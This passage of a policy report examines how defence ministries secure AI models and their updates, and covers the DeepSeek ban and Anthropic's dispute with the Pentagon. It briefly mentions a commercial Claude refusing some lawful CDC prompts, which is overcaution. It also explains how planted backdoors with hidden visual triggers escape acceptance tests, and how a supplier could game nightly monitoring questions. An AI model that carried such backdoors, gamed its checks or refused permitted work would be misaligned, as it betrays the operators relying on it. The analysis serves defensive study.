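5. **Limited release.** One unit uses the new version for a few weeks, or the new version runs alongside the old one while analysts rely only on the old one's answers.
6. **Monitoring.** Staff log what the model receives and reports, record analysts' corrections, and look for sudden or gradual changes.
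7. **Return to the old version.** The ministry keeps the previous package, including its software and settings, and practises restoring it.

Returning to the old version does not undo harm the new one has already caused. If the new version missed vehicles for ten days, reports based on its output are still in circulation, and staff need the logs to work out which frames to re-examine. The old version might also have the same backdoor, in which case comparing the two would show no difference.

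### A valid signature on a changed model

Suppose the contractor retrains the drone-footage model on snow scenes. The hash matches, the signature is valid, and the bill of materials correctly lists the new frames. The ministry then runs the original and retrained versions on 2,000 test frames, each showing one vehicle. The figures are invented.

| Test frames | Old version found | New version found |
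|---|---|---|
| Open ground (1,600) | 1,520 (95%) | 1,560 (97.5%) |
| Woodland (400) | 360 (90%) | 312 (78%) |
| All frames (2,000) | 1,880 (94%) | 1,872 (93.6%) |

The new version misses 88 vehicles in woodland, where the old one missed 40, but the overall score has fallen by less than half a point. A ministry that looked only at the overall score would probably accept the update. The fault is found at the comparison stage only because someone labelled the frames by terrain and included enough woodland.

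Suppose an employee of the contractor has also planted a backdoor that makes the new version ignore any vehicle with a white diagonal cross on its roof. No test frame shows such a cross, so the backdoor does not change any figure in the table.

Testers could paste marks onto the vehicles. Twenty simple shapes in five colours would give them 100 marks to try, possibly including a white cross. If the backdoor needed two different marks together, there would be 4,950 pairs to test, and if it needed three, 161,700 combinations, before varying size or position. Testers would still miss a trigger that was not a painted mark, such as an unusual camouflage net, a particular arrangement of vehicles or a cryptographic trigger hidden in pixel values. A backdoor detector could help, although TrojAI's detectors often did badly on unfamiliar models.

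Limited release and monitoring are unlikely to expose the backdoor either. An enemy who knows the trigger has good reason to save it for an important operation. Even once it was used, staff would learn of the missed vehicle only if an analyst, a radar or another model had spotted it.

### Downloaded versions and hosted models

A ministry that runs downloaded weights can work through all seven stages at its own pace, and the hash will show if the file changes afterwards. If the model runs on the supplier's machines, the ministry has no file to hash or quarantine. The supplier can give the service a version name, but the ministry has to trust that the name always refers to the same weights, instructions and filters.

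ETSI recommends that developers help customers prepare for changes by offering previews and versioned interfaces, which let a customer keep requesting a particular version. It also recommends that developers log changes to standing instructions, but lets them decide whether customers may see the log. Such a log would have been useful to Grok's users in May 2025. More broadly, Beykou argues in a commentary for RUSI that customers do not control components that suppliers update continuously, which makes any assurance hard to enforce.

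The ministry can still test a hosted assistant from outside by asking it the same questions every night. If the assistant usually gets 450 of 500 questions right, its score could vary by chance by up to about 13 either way, because language models vary their answers. A change that spoiled the answers to all five questions on one ally would be too small to distinguish from that variation, so testers would have to compare answers by subject. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the nightly questions and use the old model to answer them.

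| | Downloaded weights | Hosted by the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when the model changes | The ministry | The supplier, within the contract |
| Evidence that it has not changed | A matching hash | The supplier's word and repeated tests |
| Return to an old version | Possible while the ministry keeps a copy | Possible while the supplier keeps it running |
| Security fixes | Wait for the ministry to install them | Can arrive within hours |

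When a copy of a hosted model runs in a data centre on the ministry's own network, the supplier cannot replace it from outside. However, the ministry may still be unable to examine the weights if the contract keeps them secret.

### When checking takes too long

Hosted models have an advantage in security fixes. Once a supplier announces a flaw, attackers can read about it too, and the old version stays exposed while the fix is in quarantine. Slow testing can also create a backlog. If a full comparison takes six weeks and the contractor releases a version every four, the ministry has to skip releases or fall further behind.

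A short delay before installing releases can still be useful. A three-day wait would have avoided the two attacks on LiteLLM and the first malicious version of Ultralytics, which were all over within a day, but not the much slower SolarWinds attack.

How long the ministry should delay an update depends on what the update changes. A small repair to the software that loads the drone-footage model doesn't change the weights, so the ministry could check its signature, run a short test and install it within days. New weights need the full comparison. The contractor must therefore deliver software and weights separately, or an urgent repair will have to wait while a less urgent new model is tested.

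Some fixes change the model's weights, for instance when a developer retrains it to resist hidden instructions. The ministry then has to choose between keeping a model with a known weakness and installing an untested one. It can restrict what the old model can access while it tests the new one. ETSI requires developers to provide security updates where possible and to have contingency plans for when they cannot, but it sets no deadline for installing them.

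### Limits on access and a second supplier

Ordinary access limits reduce the damage from a backdoor that nobody has found. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. The staff assistant needs to read approved documents, but it does not need to send email, delete files or connect to outside servers. If the network blocks connections to outside servers, a backdoor like the one Boisvert and colleagues planted could not send the data out.

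These limits cannot stop the assistant from putting a false figure in a summary, because they must allow it to write summaries. Staff would have to check important figures against the source document to catch such errors. Analysts could likewise check a random sample of the drone frames in which the model found nothing.

Keeping a second supplier ready protects the service if the first one withdraws or loses the ministry's trust. To be ready, the replacement must already have passed the acceptance tests, have security approval and work with the ministry's documents and software. The ministry has to pay for two sets of licences and tests, and switch over from time to time to check that the arrangement works.

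The two models should not share a base. If both suppliers fine-tuned the same open-weight model, a backdoor in the base could survive in both, and a legal dispute over the base could affect both. If the bases differ, the ministry can also run the models side by side and examine the frames on which they disagree. The multinational guidance recommends comparing several models for this reason, but notes that the cost may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

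### Official guidance and everyday practice

The multinational guidance covers most of the controls above. It advises organisations to require bills of materials, choose file formats that cannot run code, check hashes and signatures, and write audit rights and continuity of service into contracts. It also warns that a hash cannot reveal changes made before the supplier published the file. The evidence for removing hidden changes is weaker than the guidance implies. It suggests that fine-tuning, compression or removing some weights can reduce some poisoning attacks, but in tests by Lin and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoors in two of three language models.

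The ETSI standard developed from a British government code of practice and earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Its predecessor, published in April 2025, contained 13 principles and 72 detailed provisions (ETSI, 2025). ETSI adopted the full European standard that December and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

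The standard requires developers to publish hashes of the components they release, and organisations to repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use. It only recommends treating a major update as a new model, with new security tests, and being able to restore a known good version. A contractor could therefore comply with the standard and still send a major update without retesting it, unless the ministry's contract required retesting. Because the standard requires hashes but not signatures, it also does not protect against an intruder who replaces a file and its hash together.

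There is little evidence about what organisations do in practice. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), draws on a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, including BAE Systems, Microsoft and government, and a September 2025 workshop with 17 people from 10 organisations. In the survey, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed suppliers because of trust or compliance problems.

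With 18 respondents, those figures correspond to 14 and 5 people. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share with limited visibility could be anywhere from about 55% to 91%. This sample was not random, since many respondents came from partners of a government-backed AI security laboratory and some worked for the same organisation. People with a professional interest in AI security probably know more about their suppliers than most, so limited visibility could be more common elsewhere.

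The workshop also identified areas where no one is clearly responsible. Build systems fetch new packages automatically, staff use AI tools that their employer has not approved, and organisations share models without agreeing who handles an incident. The report does not measure how many organisations check signatures or test updates. To counter backdoors, it recommends bills of materials, monitoring and filters that block known triggers, but these filters are useful only after someone has found the trigger.

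### How the controls match the five points of failure

The table rates the controls against the five ways a model supply chain can fail. "Partly" means a control catches some cases or limits the harm.

| Control | Poisoned data | Planted backdoor | Altered file | Update that changes behaviour | Loss of supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures on the whole package | Open | Open | Addressed, if the change came after signing | Partly: confirms who sent it | Open |
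| Signed build record | Open | Open | Partly | Partly | Open |
| AI bill of materials | Partly: traces affected products later | Partly: traces affected products later | Open | Partly: lists new components | Partly: reveals dependence |
| File format that cannot run code | Open | Open | Partly: blocks malicious code only | Open | Open |
| Training-data records | Partly: traces poison later | Open | Open | Open | Open |
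| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Open | Partly: undeclared data | Open | Partly: undeclared data | Open |
| Staged update with a fixed test set | Partly | Partly: triggers that testers try | Partly | Addressed for the conditions tested | Open |
| Limits on data and networks | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open |
| Second supplier kept ready | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Addressed |

No control fully addresses poisoned data or a planted backdoor. Combining several controls rated "partly" may not fill the gap, because they can all miss the same attack. For example, a backdoor with an unusual visual trigger, planted by an employee of the contractor before signing, could pass every file check and the comparison. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) similarly warn in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that individual defences rarely combine well.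 Against insiders, they suggest dividing duties so that the person who trains a model cannot also approve its release.

The evidence behind these ratings is uneven. Cryptographers have spent decades trying to break the main signature schemes. The SolarWinds and LiteLLM attackers did not need to break them, because they added their code before the software was signed. Researchers have tested file scanners against synthetic malware and Proof-of-Training-Steps against a few simple attacks. Studies of bills of materials measure the completeness of these documents, but not whether they have helped anyone stop an attack.

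The case for staged updates, access limits and a second supplier rests mainly on expert judgement and experience with ordinary software. There appears to be no published trial in which attackers tried to get backdoored models through a defence ministry's update process. A ministry could run one by having a red team insert backdoored versions among genuine updates, without warning the testers, and counting how many reach limited release.

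## Bans on foreign models and the exclusion of suppliers

Since no test can rule out a backdoor, a government may instead decide whose models to accept. In December 2025 the US Congress banned the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek from defence work. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American developer, after a dispute about how the armed forces could use its models.

### What the American ban covers

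Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly law that sets US defence policy, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to have DeepSeek's AI removed from the department's systems and devices. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, the investment firm that owns DeepSeek, and from any organisation that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use any of this AI to perform a defence contract. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

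For other developers, the section only requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance. He may exclude a company's AI if he finds that it threatens national security and the company meets one of three conditions: it is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, it is subject to unchecked influence from one of those states, or it is on certain US trade or military blacklists. Contractors then have to stop using that AI too.

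Section 1532 does not stop a contractor from using Alibaba's Qwen models unless the Secretary has issued guidance that covers them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) make the section sound wider by describing a ban on AI from all four countries. WilmerHale also notes that section 6604 gives similar instructions to the Director of National Intelligence, so intelligence agencies have a parallel rule.

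The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, counter-terrorism and other operations, or for "mission critical functions". Without the testing waiver, the department could not study DeepSeek's models for backdoors. The "mission critical" waiver is broad enough to let the department keep using a banned model if an important system depended on it.

### Derivatives of a banned model

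The section covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any "successor" to it, but does not define a successor or mention models that other firms build from DeepSeek's weights. The table applies this wording to cases a contractor might meet. Its less certain answers are interpretations that no court appears to have tested.

| Case | Does section 1532 ban it? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own weights on a Pentagon computer | Yes, without a waiver |
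| DeepSeek's small version of R1, built on Meta's Llama | Yes, because DeepSeek developed it |
| DeepSeek's weights, fine-tuned and renamed by an American firm | Unclear |
| An American model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Probably not |
| A contractor's programmers using DeepSeek to write code for a defence contract | Yes |
| The same programmers using DeepSeek for a civilian customer | No |
| Qwen, in any of these roles | Only if the Secretary issues guidance |

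Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* compares the ban with section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which kept equipment from the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei out of the defence supply chain. An inspector can open a cabinet and look for Huawei hardware, but a fine-tuned model carries no label showing its origin, and its seller may not know where the weights came from.

Section 1532 also does not say how to check compliance. It does not require contractors to declare their models, and it provides for no tests, inspections or penalties of its own. Other parts of the act may help. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on AI cyber security, and section 1513 for security standards for the AI that the department buys. According to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the act's AI security standards deal with supply-chain risks, tampering and data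 theft. Such standards could apply to American models as well as Chinese ones, so they address hidden changes more directly than a ban on one company.

Congress can revise the list in each year's act. Work on the next act began with a House bill in May 2026, and the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) followed in June.

### Restrictions elsewhere

The US military acted before Congress did. In January 2025 the Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek for work or personal tasks, and the Pentagon began blocking the company's website after some staff had used it.

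Three other governments restricted DeepSeek within about two weeks. Taiwan told its public bodies to stop using DeepSeek. Australia ordered federal departments, including Defence, to remove its products, apps and web services from government devices. South Korea's defence ministry blocked access to the service on military computers connected to the internet. The main concern was that users' data would reach China. Blocking a website addresses that concern well, but it doesn't stop a contractor who already has the weights from running the model.

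China restricts foreign models through an approval rule. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion must first pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. By 2025 regulators had registered hundreds of Chinese models and none of the leading American chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve customers in China, so the rule is not the only barrier. The rule exempts research institutes that use a model without offering it to the public, so it would not by itself stop them from using an American one.

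### The argument for a ban

The security argument for banning Chinese models has four premises: the developer's government can compel the developer to act, the developer could plant a backdoor, the buyer could not find it, and an enemy could trigger it at a critical moment.

Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence agencies, so the first premise is well founded. However, handing over stored data is much simpler than training a hidden fault into a model, and there is no public evidence that China has ordered a developer to do the latter. Other states can also put pressure on developers. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to make the company supply its models without restrictions. A British buyer of an American model therefore also faces some risk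 that the US government will compel the developer. The buyer treats the two cases differently because it judges that Washington is much less likely than Beijing to want British systems to fail.

Experiments in planting backdoors support the second premise, since a supplier controls the training data and needs to poison only a few examples. The best counterargument is that DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a backdoor in them would reach Chinese companies and foreign researchers as well as armed forces, and its discovery could ruin the developer's business abroad. This makes a crude backdoor unlikely, but it is a weaker argument against one that responds only to signs of an American military user, because other users would never trigger it and a government preparing for war might accept the commercial loss.

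The third premise is true of every supplier. In the Anthropic litigation, the Pentagon conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Neomi Rao also used the words "black box" about Claude, Anthropic's model, at a hearing in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A Chinese open-weight model is in one respect easier to check than a leading American one, because the buyer can scan its weights. If the buyer can't rule out a backdoor in either, any reason to ban only the Chinese model must come from the first premise.

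Supporters of open-weight models answer the fourth premise by arguing that a ministry can host the models locally, which removes most of the risks of DeepSeek's hosted service. But a backdoor can still be triggered on a closed network, because the trigger can be in a camera frame or document that the model processes. The trigger could also be something the ministry itself enters, such as the name of one of its units.

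Local hosting therefore weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Each premise is a possibility with no probability attached, so whether a ban is sensible depends largely on what the ministry would give up. If a friendlier supplier sells a model that does the job equally well, even a very small risk is reason enough to avoid the Chinese one. Booz Allen's finding that some Chinese models wrote weaker code for government users is another reason to avoid them, if it holds up.

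A ban on foreign models does more harm where there is no equal substitute. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model during its July 2026 investigation because American hosted services refused the work. A country with no leading developer of its own would lose access to most of the best models if it banned all foreign-trained ones.

### What a ban leaves uncovered

A ban on DeepSeek does not protect against poisoned web pages in an American developer's training data, a disloyal employee of a British contractor, or an intruder who swaps the model file before the contractor signs it. The attacks on SolarWinds and LiteLLM passed through suppliers that no ban on foreign firms would have excluded.

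A ban can worsen the remaining risks if it leaves a ministry with fewer suppliers. If the Pentagon had banned every foreign model and bought only from Anthropic, it would have had no other supplier when their dispute began.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, reached the Pentagon in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

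In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI surveillance could do when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

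On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that needed time six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with it.

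The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive defence systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic sued on 9 March, over the first in a California district court and over the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

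### What the Pentagon alleged

The main document behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model might degrade as the company introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

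Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it has no access to a model after handing it over. It cannot see the prompts, change the weights or shut the model down. To update Claude, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

The government then dropped the claim about mid-operation interference and made a better argument, that Anthropic might poison a future version. A supplier could train a backdoor into a new model, and the detection trials give little reason to think that ordinary acceptance tests would find it. The district court noted that the Pentagon had not discussed in its record why its testing would be insufficient. Even if it had made that case, the argument would also have applied to OpenAI and Google.

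The government's case also concerned control. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably object to having to do this during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

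The California record contains no allegation that Anthropic had tampered with a model or that a foreign state controlled the company, and published accounts of the Washington case mention none. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

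### Two courts and two definitions

The courts reached opposite results, partly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
| What the supplier might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Similar acts, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
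| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes: the law concerns an "adversary" | No |
| Early ruling | Suspended the designation, 26 March | Refused to suspend it, 8 April |
| Final ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit the definition. She found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures and that the wrong official had written the risk assessment. She also concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext for punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

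The D.C. Circuit had weighed the interests differently from the start. It refused to suspend the designation after weighing financial harm to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision, noting that Anthropic itself says it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a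 contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts also described Claude's restrictions differently. Lin found that the usage policy for military customers was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Katsas described restrictions inside the model. Both descriptions can be correct, because training makes Claude refuse some requests even if the contract allows them. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

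A model that refuses a lawful order is a problem for a commander, even if its developer has been open about the limits. But this problem differs from a backdoor because the buyer knows about the limits and can test for refusals before deployment. Banerjee and Aarne use a definition of model integrity that concerns secret or unauthorised changes, so an openly declared restriction does not breach it. The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA puts both problems under one legal label, so another government can no longer tell from the label alone whether the Pentagon suspects sabotage.

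Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling for its breadth, asking whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk. The court also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. That is true of every AI developer, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon should exclude one rather than another.

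On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The FASCSA designation remains in force, despite the California ruling, until a court or the Pentagon changes it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat it as an active obligation.

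### How long removal took

Some civilian agencies removed Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management announced on 27 February that it had blocked access, and the Treasury had removed all Anthropic models within about a week. Staff who use a hosted chatbot for general office work can switch to another quickly, even if they prefer the old one.

The Pentagon needed much longer. A memo of 5 March gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Yet in September the Pentagon had moved only about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish by October, more than seven months after Hegseth's announcement, even though it had money, political backing and several other American suppliers. The California injunction may have slowed the work, although it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

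Congress allowed 30 days to remove DeepSeek, while Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months. The difference roughly reflects how much the Pentagon depended on each, since it probably had few DeepSeek systems and many that used Claude. The longer period also contradicted Hegseth's statement, in the same announcement, that Anthropic was a danger to national security. If he believed that the company might sabotage its models, the Pentagon was relying on a suspected saboteur during active operations; otherwise, the long phase-out was an ordinary change of supplier.

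Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April officials discussed Mythos, the company's new model for cyber security work, and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin treated this as evidence that the government did not genuinely fear sabotage. It also suggests that officials did not think other suppliers' models were a full substitute.

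Contractors had the hardest job because Claude was often built into other products. Trade associations told the California court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full restrictions stood.

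Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic had no basis in law, as the government later conceded. The FASCSA rules are narrower. Unlike the DeepSeek ban, however, they may require contractors whose contracts include the standard FASCSA clauses to find and report where they use Anthropic's products on government work, directly or through a subcontractor. A complete AI bill of materials would speed up that search.

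The dispute also matters to allies. A British company that sells to both the Pentagon and the MoD might have to remove Claude from its American work, and might then remove it from its British work too, to avoid maintaining two versions of one product. The MoD could then lose the model because of a dispute in Washington, even though neither its own policy nor the model had changed.

### American models in Chinese military research

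China also depends on US models. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese AI systems for defence (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

In this arrangement, the American model is the teacher and the Chinese model is the student. Neither China's approval rule nor the American companies' refusal to serve China has prevented this.

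This dependence is weaker than the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. If OpenAI closed every account behind the research, the finished Chinese models would keep working, because their users hold the weights. The researchers would lose a source of training data for the next version, but might replace it with another model's answers or with records they had saved.

Training on the answers of American models exposes the Chinese armed forces to some of the same integrity risks. Boisvert and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a lasting weakness from a teacher model misled by hidden instructions. An American developer that recognised a military researcher's account could, in principle, send it subtly wrong answers, though there is no public evidence that any has done so. The Chinese researchers would then have to search their own models for the fault with the same imperfect detectors.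 The Reuters review covers papers and patents, which describe research, so it does not show how many of these models Chinese forces have put into service.

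## How national cyber strategies treat dependence on suppliers

The American bans name companies that defence contractors must avoid. Britain's *National Cyber Strategy 2022* (Cabinet Office, 2021) instead sets a general aim of relying less on technology from states with different values. The strategy came out on 15 December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, with a vision for 2030 and results to achieve by 2025. By 3 December 2026, the government had not published a successor.

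### What the 2022 strategy promised

Steve Barclay, then the minister for the Cabinet Office, wrote in the foreword that two core aims were to strengthen Britain's position in technologies critical to cyber security and to limit reliance on individual suppliers or technologies "developed under regimes that do not share our values".

"Individual suppliers" could mean any single supplier, including an American one, because only a technology can be "developed". The more natural reading is that both the suppliers and the technologies come from such regimes.

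In a later chapter, the government uses a different test, promising to build up domestic industry where reliance on "non-allied sources of supply" poses unacceptable security risks. Countries that share values are not always allies. When the strategy came out, Britain's two main remaining suppliers of 5G equipment were Ericsson and Nokia, from Sweden and Finland, two democracies that had not yet joined NATO.

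The strategy has five parts, called pillars, and the third covers technology. Its main promises for 2025 were:

- to set up a team in government to spot important technologies early, and to expand the research of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)
- to gain "sovereign and allied advantage" through secure chip design, laboratories for telecoms and industrial control systems, and advice on the risks of foreign investment
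- to keep Britain among the few countries that can make their own cryptography for government and the armed forces
- to give users "trustworthy and diverse supply" through a security law for connected consumer products and tougher standards for cloud, software and managed-service companies
- to influence international technical standards, partly through a pilot AI standards hub.

Under Britain's national cyber strategy, officials were to choose priorities using the Own-Collaborate-Access framework from the government's 2021 review of foreign and defence policy. Britain would own some technologies from research to production, develop others with partners, and buy the rest. The strategy acknowledges that Britain cannot have sovereign capability in every important technology. It puts military cryptography in the "own" group but does not assign AI models to any group.

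In the second pillar, on resilience, the government promises to identify where digital supply chains are too concentrated, map the suppliers that several departments share, and set clear requirements for them. These promises could matter more to a ministry that depends on a hosted model. They could cover an American company even though the United States shares British values.

The strategy's list of technologies vital to cyber power includes AI and briefly refers to "the need to secure AI systems". Other passages mention chips for AI, bias in algorithms, and the use of machine learning to detect attacks. The passages on defence are mainly about cryptography, offensive cyber operations and the need for more resilient military systems, and none discusses the AI models that the armed forces might buy.

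The strategy contains nothing on model weights, training data or updates to AI models. It does describe the SolarWinds attack, so officials knew that a trusted supplier's update could carry malicious code. Few departments used large AI models in 2021, which partly explains the gap. But *BadNets* had appeared in 2017, and the American TrojAI programme had begun in 2020. The NCSC published principles for securing machine learning in August 2022, but only as guidance.

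### The precedent of 5G equipment

The strategy gives telecoms as its example of successful intervention. In January 2020 the government decided to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks and to cap its share of the rest at 35%. In July it banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered operators to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and to delay 5G by two to three years. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 then gave ministers the power to issue binding orders to operators.

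The July ban resulted from a US decision in May 2020 to restrict Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, whose security Britain could not be confident of managing. A ministry that builds on a Chinese AI model could face a similar problem if American sanctions changed how the developer trains or supports later versions.

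Britain had also tried inspection first. From 2010 a centre in Oxfordshire, paid for by Huawei and overseen by British officials, examined the company's software. The centre's oversight board later reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because inspectors had trouble proving that the code they had read was the code running in the networks. A hash largely solves that problem for a downloaded AI model, but nobody can read a model's weights the way the inspectors could read Huawei's code.

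The comparison with 5G is weaker on replacements. Operators could buy from Ericsson or Nokia, so the ban caused expense and delay but did not leave Britain without 5G. If Britain excluded both Chinese and American models, it would have few leading ones left to choose from.

### What Britain delivered

The Cabinet Office's *National Cyber Strategy 2022 Annual Progress Report 2022* (2023) lists four key achievements in technology. The government launched the AI standards hub, published a security code that all 13 major app-store operators were adopting, issued a guide to connected public places, and won a seat on the council of the UN's telecoms agency. None of these activities shows whether Britain came to rely less on any supplier.

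Officials track progress against about 120 indicators, but the government keeps the framework confidential because it contains sensitive information. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it measures supplier dependence. In the report's foreword, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, discussed AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, but not as a product that government buys.

Later assessments found that government cyber security was weak. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in January 2025 that independent reviewers had found significant gaps in the defences of 58 critical government IT systems. The 2022 strategy had promised that every public body would be able to resist known attack methods by 2030. A year after the audit, the government admitted that it would miss this target, according to techUK's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen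 public sector cyber security*. Departments will probably struggle to check AI models for unknown attacks if they cannot yet protect ordinary systems from known ones.

### The plans that followed

The admission came in the Government Cyber Action Plan, which covers the public sector and is separate from the National Cyber Action Plan for the wider economy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services* announced the government plan on 6 January 2026, with more than £210 million and a central Government Cyber Unit. A more proactive approach to supply-chain risk is part of the last of the plan's three phases, which techUK dates to April 2029.

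The government also recruited companies to promote its Software Security Code of Practice, which aims to reduce attacks through software suppliers. The code is voluntary, yet government figures in Computer Weekly's *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience* (2026) show that more than 59% of British organisations had suffered some disruption after such an attack in the previous 12 months.

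The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had its second reading in the House of Commons on the same day, would impose binding duties. It would bring data-centre operators under the telecoms regulator Ofcom and larger managed-service providers under the Information Commissioner's Office. The staff assistant might run in a regulated data centre, but the data-centre rules would not cover how the model behaves. The bill updates 2018 regulations that cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, but not defence. Martin (2026) reports in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that enforcement is not expected before 2028.

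On 12 October 2026 the government also announced, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that it would use advanced AI to find weaknesses in government systems, consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and prepare for incidents caused by AI agents. The AI Security Institute was also evaluating the latest models. None of these measures limits dependence on a supplier. The government's support for "AI verification" could be more useful to a defence buyer, because it means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system, but the government had yet to publish the details.

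The budget later that month provided money for AI security. The four sums that Martin lists come to £290 million:

- £120 million over four years for the AI Security Institute
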